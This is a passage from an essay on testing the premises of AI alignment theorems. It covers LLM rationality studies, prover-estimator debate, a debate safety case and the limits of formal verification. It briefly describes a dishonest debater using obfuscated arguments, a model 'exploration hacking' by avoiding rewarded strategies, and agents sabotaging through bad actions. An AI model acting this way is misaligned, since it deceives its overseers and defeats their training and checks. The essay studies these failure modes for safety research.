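Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested a version of GPT-3.5 on budget decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its average index was close to 1 in every area, slightly above the human average. The scores depended on how the prompts framed the choices, so the premise held better within one framing than across several.

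A high index is also easy to get. A model that always spends half its budget on each good scores exactly 1, even if one of the goods is poison, because this rule maximizes the product of the two quantities.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and for the largest, fewer than 1% of the preferences checked formed a cycle. This figure measures how often contradictions occur, not how severe they are, which is what Afriat's index measures. A model could have many cycles among outcomes it values almost equally, or a single severe one.

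*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) breaks economic rationality into many separate skills and scores models on questions that have correct answers. A model can pass such a test by recognizing that cyclic preferences are irrational and still choose in a cycle when it makes its own decisions. The relevant evidence for a theorem about an agent's behaviour is therefore the agent's choices.

### How prover-estimator debate works

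In the AI safety method called *debate*, two AI systems argue over an answer that is too hard for a person to check directly. One breaks the answer into subclaims, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. A dishonest debater can defeat this method with an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater claims it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no actual factor. Both debaters can quickly verify that the number is not prime, but neither can find a range for which the claim is false.

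Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, revise a protocol from 2025 in which the second debater no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The *prover* answers the question. The *estimator* gives a probability for the answer, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger when the two agree.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
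3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. This subclaim becomes the new claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
4. In each round, the prover wins the bet to the extent that the estimator's new probabilities contradict the old one in the predicted direction. A person judges the last claim.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose a dishonest prover claims, for each of 1,000 ranges, that the range contains no factor, and one of these claims is false. The estimator can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, and a prover who can't find the false claim can't profit from these probabilities.

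An honest prover needs a *stable* argument, because the estimator can split one big lie into small errors across many subclaims. An argument has stability constant ρ if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability change the main claim's probability by at most ρε. For an argument with nine true subclaims, ρ is 9 if the main claim needs all of them, because nine 1% chances of failure can add up to 9%. If it needs only a majority, ρ is 9/5 = 1.8, because at least five must fail together for the main claim to fail.

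The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ, so the estimator loses more by lying than it gains. Suppose ρ = 2 and the estimator's first probability is wrong by 0.8. To stay consistent, it must be wrong by at least 0.4 on some subclaim, then 0.2, then 0.1 after three rounds. The person's judgment then adds 0.1 to the estimator's loss on average, while the initial lie reduced that loss by only 0.8/2⁴ = 0.05.

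With d rounds of subclaims, an honest prover can secure an expected reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). For five rounds, this is about 1/34 if ρ = 1.8, but 1/531,441 if ρ = 9, which is almost too small for training to detect.

Stability matters only for honest provers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, even without it, some estimator keeps a dishonest prover's reward close to zero. But their method of constructing this estimator needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 134 million when q is nine.

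### Errors that occur together

The 2025 version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. It limited the error in each subclaim's probability given the answers to the earlier subclaims. Suppose nine subclaims are all true, and the estimator gives a 99% chance that all are true and a 1% chance that all are false. Each subclaim's probability is wrong by only 1%, but given that the first subclaim is false, the estimator gives the second no chance of being true, an error of 100%. The old stability premise therefore put no limit on the harm such an estimator could do.

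The 2026 definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability, whatever pattern the errors follow. This repairs the proof but conflicts with the old theorem's assumption that errors at least halve from subclaims to main claim (ρ = 1/2). Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the main claim depends on its subclaims at all, because the subclaims can all fail together.

A similar problem affects the evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that the original version obtained stable arguments by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, and that a judge would need some reason to believe the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out what happens if all the pieces share one blind spot. Each can have the same error rate as honest evidence, but they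 all fail at once, so adding more of them has no effect.

Even a slight correlation between errors can make a majority vote much less reliable. If each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 101 pieces is wrong about once in 10²⁴ cases. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the majority can be wrong in about 0.6% of cases, however many pieces there are. Checking the pieces one at a time can't reveal the correlation, and estimating it for a single pair to within 0.01 takes roughly 40,000 cases with known answers. The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, but concedes that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

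It is still unknown whether real questions have stable arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, said that the 2025 premise excluded any proof that needs every step to be correct. The new definition allows such proofs, but the reward for them can be too small to be useful, as the case of ρ = 9 shows.

### Training language models to debate

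In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of the 2025 protocol. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages, and other language models stood in for the human judge. Prover and estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The estimator learned directly from the judge's verdicts after every batch of debates, while the prover was trained with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

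Several premises failed together:

- The estimator did not become well calibrated. Its accuracy wavered around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.
- The arguments were not stable. Subclaims drifted away from the claims they should have supported.
- The prover did not learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. Its behaviour barely moved from the original model's, and its average reward was mostly negative.
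- The judge's verdicts were noisy, so the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

Training did not produce reliable debates, so the conclusion failed too. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

Guan and Hou's experiment doesn't establish their explanation for the failure, a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. The 1-billion-parameter prover had at most 20 updates over at most 100 batches and hardly changed, so the failure could be due to bad incentives or too little training. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

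The theory also predicts this low reward when its premises fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if the prover lacks stable arguments or can't answer its own subclaims. A developer who applied that check here would have rejected the trained system. However, the check depends on a reliable judge, and the judge here was unreliable.

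### Comparing the five cases

| Premise | What researchers measured | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness stays below 2/η | Sharpness during training | At or just above 2/η | Premise fails, but the loss still falls in the long run |
| Reward errors have light tails | Extreme scores of reward models | Consistent with light tails | Premise roughly holds |
| In-context learning is Bayesian | Drift in a model's own forecasts | Martingale violations | Premise fails, but simple predictions still follow the evidence |
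| Choices maximize some utility | Afriat's index and preference cycles | Index near 1, few cycles in the largest models | Premise roughly holds within one framing |
| Debaters are calibrated, stable and well trained | Rewards, calibration and transcripts | All three break down | Premise and conclusion both fail |

In the first and third rows, the stronger conclusions fail along with their premises. The loss does not fall at every step, and the model's long-run forecasts drift. Researchers discovered that weaker conclusions survive only because they measured the conclusions as well as the premises. If they had measured only the sharpness, they would have predicted that training diverges.

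The last row is the hardest to learn from, because so many premises failed at once and each failure may have caused others. Incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, noisy verdicts make the estimator hard to train, and a poor estimator gives the prover little to learn from. Guan and Hou propose separating these effects in later experiments by starting with claims that a program can check exactly, training the estimator until it is calibrated, and freezing it before training the prover. If the prover still failed to learn, unreliable verdicts and a poorly calibrated estimator could not be the cause.

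## Writing down what the theorem does and does not show

Once someone has derived a bound and tested trained models against the premises, the theorist has to report the result so that readers can tell what a proof supports, what a measurement supports and what nobody has checked. A complete statement has six entries:

1. A conclusion precise enough to fail. "The estimates are within 0.1" qualifies, but "the estimates are accurate" does not.
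2. Every premise that the proof uses, each with a measure of departure.
3. A bound on how badly the conclusion can fail for a given departure, or the words "none known".
4. The breakdown value for the stated conclusion, or the best known limits on it.
5. The largest measured departure, with the system, the inputs and the source of the measurement.
6. The premises that nobody can yet test, with the reason.

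A premise belongs in the list even if its bound is "none known". If the theorist leaves it out, readers can't tell whether it is harmless or unexamined.

### The world-model theorem, written out

The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows how to recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals. A breakdown value needs a definite conclusion, such as "every recovered probability is within 0.1 of the true one" for an agent that handles goals up to depth 101 with a worst-case failure rate δ. The theorem's bound on the error is largest when the true probability is one half, where it equals √(0.005/(1 − δ)). The conclusion therefore holds for any δ up to 50%.

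| Premise | Measure of departure | Bound on the error | Breakdown value | Measured in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does well on every goal the method uses | Worst-case failure rate δ | √(0.005/(1 − δ)) | At least 0.5 | 1 for every agent |
| The agent never randomizes | How random its first action is | About 0.11 at δ = 0 | No tolerance proved | None measured |
| The agent sees the whole state | How much is hidden | About 0.11 at δ = 0 | No tolerance proved | Zero by design |
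| Transition probabilities never change | Largest change | None given | Unknown | Zero by design |
| Every state is reachable from every other | Chance of getting stuck | None given | Unknown | Zero by design |

The figure of 0.11 comes from Cifuentes' extension of the theorem. It is just too large to guarantee an error of 0.1, even for an agent that never fails. A summary in words could be:

> Suppose an environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and no dead ends. Suppose also that a deterministic agent sees the whole state and, on every either-or goal the method uses, has at least half the best achievable chance of success. If the goals go up to depth 101, the agent's choices determine every transition probability to within 0.1, but the estimate for an event rarer than about 1.4% can be 0. No agent in the published test met the success condition, although the method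 recovered a 20-state environment with a low average error. Nobody can list the states of the open internet, so nobody can check that an agent there sees the whole state or that the transition probabilities stay fixed.

Compare this with a summary that a reader might take from the title, *General agents contain world models*:

> Any capable AI agent contains an accurate model of the world, so developers can extract that model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

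This has some basis in the paper. The abstract covers "any agent capable of generalizing to multi-step goal-directed tasks", and Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could support safety methods that need accurate predictions. But a safety check mainly needs to find rare disasters, which the estimates can miss. The theorem also doesn't cover irreversible disasters, because it assumes there is a way back from every state.

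Listing the premises can also show that a result is stronger than stated. The theorem assumes a low failure rate on all goals up to a given depth, but the proof uses only a small set of them, so the conclusion still holds for an agent that fails on the others.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, already asks for part of this. Authors must append a checklist of yes/no questions, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes as a way to check reproducibility, transparency and ethics. Under the checklist's guidance on limitations, authors should point out strong assumptions, such as independence, noiseless data or a correctly specified model, and explain how robust the results are when those assumptions fail. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers in computational linguistics, makes almost the same request.

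However, an author can answer "yes" by pointing to a paragraph that lists the assumptions and gives no bound, measurement or breakdown value. There is little evidence on how authors handle the question. In 2024 NeurIPS offered authors an optional language-model assistant that compared papers with the checklist, but only the authors saw the results. NeurIPS (2024) called this kind of vetting relatively clear-cut. Checking whether a paper links to its code may be clear-cut, but judging an answer about robustness can require a new proof.

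Authors also have a reason to include theorems that don't support their main claims. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) recall that an experienced postdoc told Lipton early in his PhD that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to read them as a sign of technical depth. They use the economist Paul Romer's word *mathiness* for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how the two are connected.

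One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. It included a convergence theorem for convex losses, although it was mainly about training on losses that aren't convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was also wrong. In the template, convexity would have its own row, which could now include Tran and colleagues' measurement showing that GPT-2 is beyond the breakdown value of one proof that assumes convexity.

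Another example is a claim about local minima, points where every small change to the weights increases the loss. One paper cited a result from statistical physics to claim that, in high dimensions, all local minima of certain random functions are likely to have an error very close to the lowest possible. Without a bound on the gap between the two errors, Lipton and Steinhardt could not tell exactly what this meant. Their best guess was that the gap is small for typical parameter values, not that it vanishes as the dimension grows.

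They also criticize their own papers, including one in which Steinhardt discussed a theoretical concept with little relevance to the proposed algorithm. They suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or get a system working.

An abstract can separate what is proved from what is tested and what is conjectured. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (Innocenti, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proves that many points where training can stall become easier to escape under a particular training method, but only for networks without non-linear steps between layers. Its abstract states this restriction, mentions experiments on non-linear networks separately, and labels the general claim a conjecture. The introduction is looser and describes the experiments as showing that the linear theory "holds for non-linear networks".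 Experiments can confirm the theory's predictions on the networks tested, but they don't extend the theorem to non-linear networks.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is probably the fullest example for alignment. It describes a hypothetical AI system that does research for its developer inside an offline datacentre. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The developer trains the system with a debate protocol, such as prover-estimator debate, and keeps training it during use.

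| Claim | What a proof could support | What rests on experiment or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training has produced nearly optimal debaters | Efficient debaters of this kind exist | Training finds them |
| Nearly optimal debaters are mostly correct | Debate matches a full examination of every argument | A full examination finds the truth |
| The error rate stays low during use | Nothing in the sketch | Continued training works as intended |
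| Rare errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The number of bad actions to expect | The number of bad actions that sabotage requires |

The first claim has the largest gap. The evidence that training can find such debaters comes from simpler games, and Buhl and colleagues call it weak. A model might also avoid strategies that training would reward so that training can't reinforce them, which is called *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main obstacle, but they call that view "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence for it blank. They also say that nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

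For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractical process in which judges examine every possible argument and counterargument. A proof can connect the two, but whether the impractical process finds the truth depends partly on the judges. Buhl and colleagues propose testing people in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where the correct answers are known, and warn that the results may not carry over to other subjects. They also provide no evidence that arguments are stable. In prover-estimator debate, this gap affects usefulness more than safety, because the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later theorem supplies part of the mathematics for these two claims, but it doesn't show that training works or that judges are reliable.

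The fourth claim needs another premise. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The agent then averages 10 bad actions per run. If errors are independent, 30 or more occur in about one run in 4 million. But an agent with the same average could make 30 errors in a third of its runs and none in the rest. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as on the average.

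The conclusion requires all four claims, so 90% confidence in each guarantees only 60% confidence in the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues themselves call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques". Their blank entries show researchers which evidence to look for next.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases often justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas older safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The objection seems to apply less to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which they wrote for a system that doesn't exist yet, but it applies to any table of premises that nobody updates. If developers retrain a model, the measured departures in the table still describe the old one.

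### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes AI systems well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for any real system.

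A checker would have rejected the faulty proof about Adam and accepted a corrected one, but the corrected proof would still cover only convex losses. Similarly, Lorell's Lean proof about natural latents establishes the factor of 1,771, but not that a person and an AI system make the same predictions or that either one's latents have small errors.

A checker will accept a theorem even if nothing interesting can satisfy its premises. For example, a theorem about prover-estimator debate that combined the corrected definition of stability with the 2025 assumption that errors halve could pass every check but apply to no useful argument.

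Software verification has produced several mistakes of this general kind:

- The formal statement can be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a cryptography library whose formal specification computed a different function from the official encryption standard. A complete proof would have shown that the code matched the wrong function. The developers had also set the checker to accept the relevant proof without checking it.
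- The error can lie outside the part that the proof covers. As kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, recounts, random testing of a verified compression program exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.
- The announcement can be too broad. One company announced a project to verify the correctness of "all of the core RV-64 chips" in a system for proving that computations ran correctly. Gunton explains that the work established strong security properties for certain parts, and describes known limitations as well as gaps that came to light later.

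Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends replacing "we verified Y" with "we verified properties X of Y" and listing everything the reader still has to trust. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing for the company behind the cryptography library, also stresses being precise about guarantees and says the company has begun revising its documentation.

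A recent project by Anthropic and the company Theorem shows what a well-scoped claim looks like. Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and guarantee that each one exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The guarantee has explicit conditions:

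- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory.
- The processor (of a type called RISC-V) and the Linux operating system behave as the formal model describes.

Anyone can check whether a planned use meets the first two conditions. If a program uses several threads or receives a larger file, the theorem gives no guarantee, and no bound covers programs that almost meet the conditions. A program can also meet every condition and still compute the wrong answer. Anthropic is publishing the components that readers have to trust and the specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe. The introduction to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the goal less carefully, as proving that code is "free of bugs".

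### Would this discourage early theory?

A theorist with a new idea may have no bounds or measurements, so a table full of "none known" could look worse to reviewers than not raising the question at all. Lipton and Steinhardt report related objections from readers of their drafts. Some suggested that faster, messier research might make more progress overall, just as training on noisy random batches often works better than computing each step exactly. Others worried that strict standards would keep out unusual ideas, and Lipton and Steinhardt note that in economics a single paper can take years to publish.

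They reply that the extra work is often a few days of experiments and more careful writing. They offer their standards as guidelines, and would rather see an author break them than withhold a good idea. But they warn that overworked reviewers can start judging by checklist and rewarding formulaic papers, and a reporting template could make that worse.

Conference rules offer some protection to authors who state their limitations, if reviewers follow them. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in one of its tracks that authors should generally gain, not lose, by being open about limitations, and that answering "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. The main guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) also include a category for ideas too large for one paper to validate, but these ideas must be highly original and significant.

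In alignment theory, admitting gaps has sometimes prompted work that filled them. Turner and colleagues' open question about symmetries led to a stronger result the following year, and Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for a proof they didn't have. An exploratory paper can therefore reasonably list its premises with "none known" beside most of them. A developer who cites the same theorem as a reason to deploy a system needs the missing numbers or other evidence that the system is safe.
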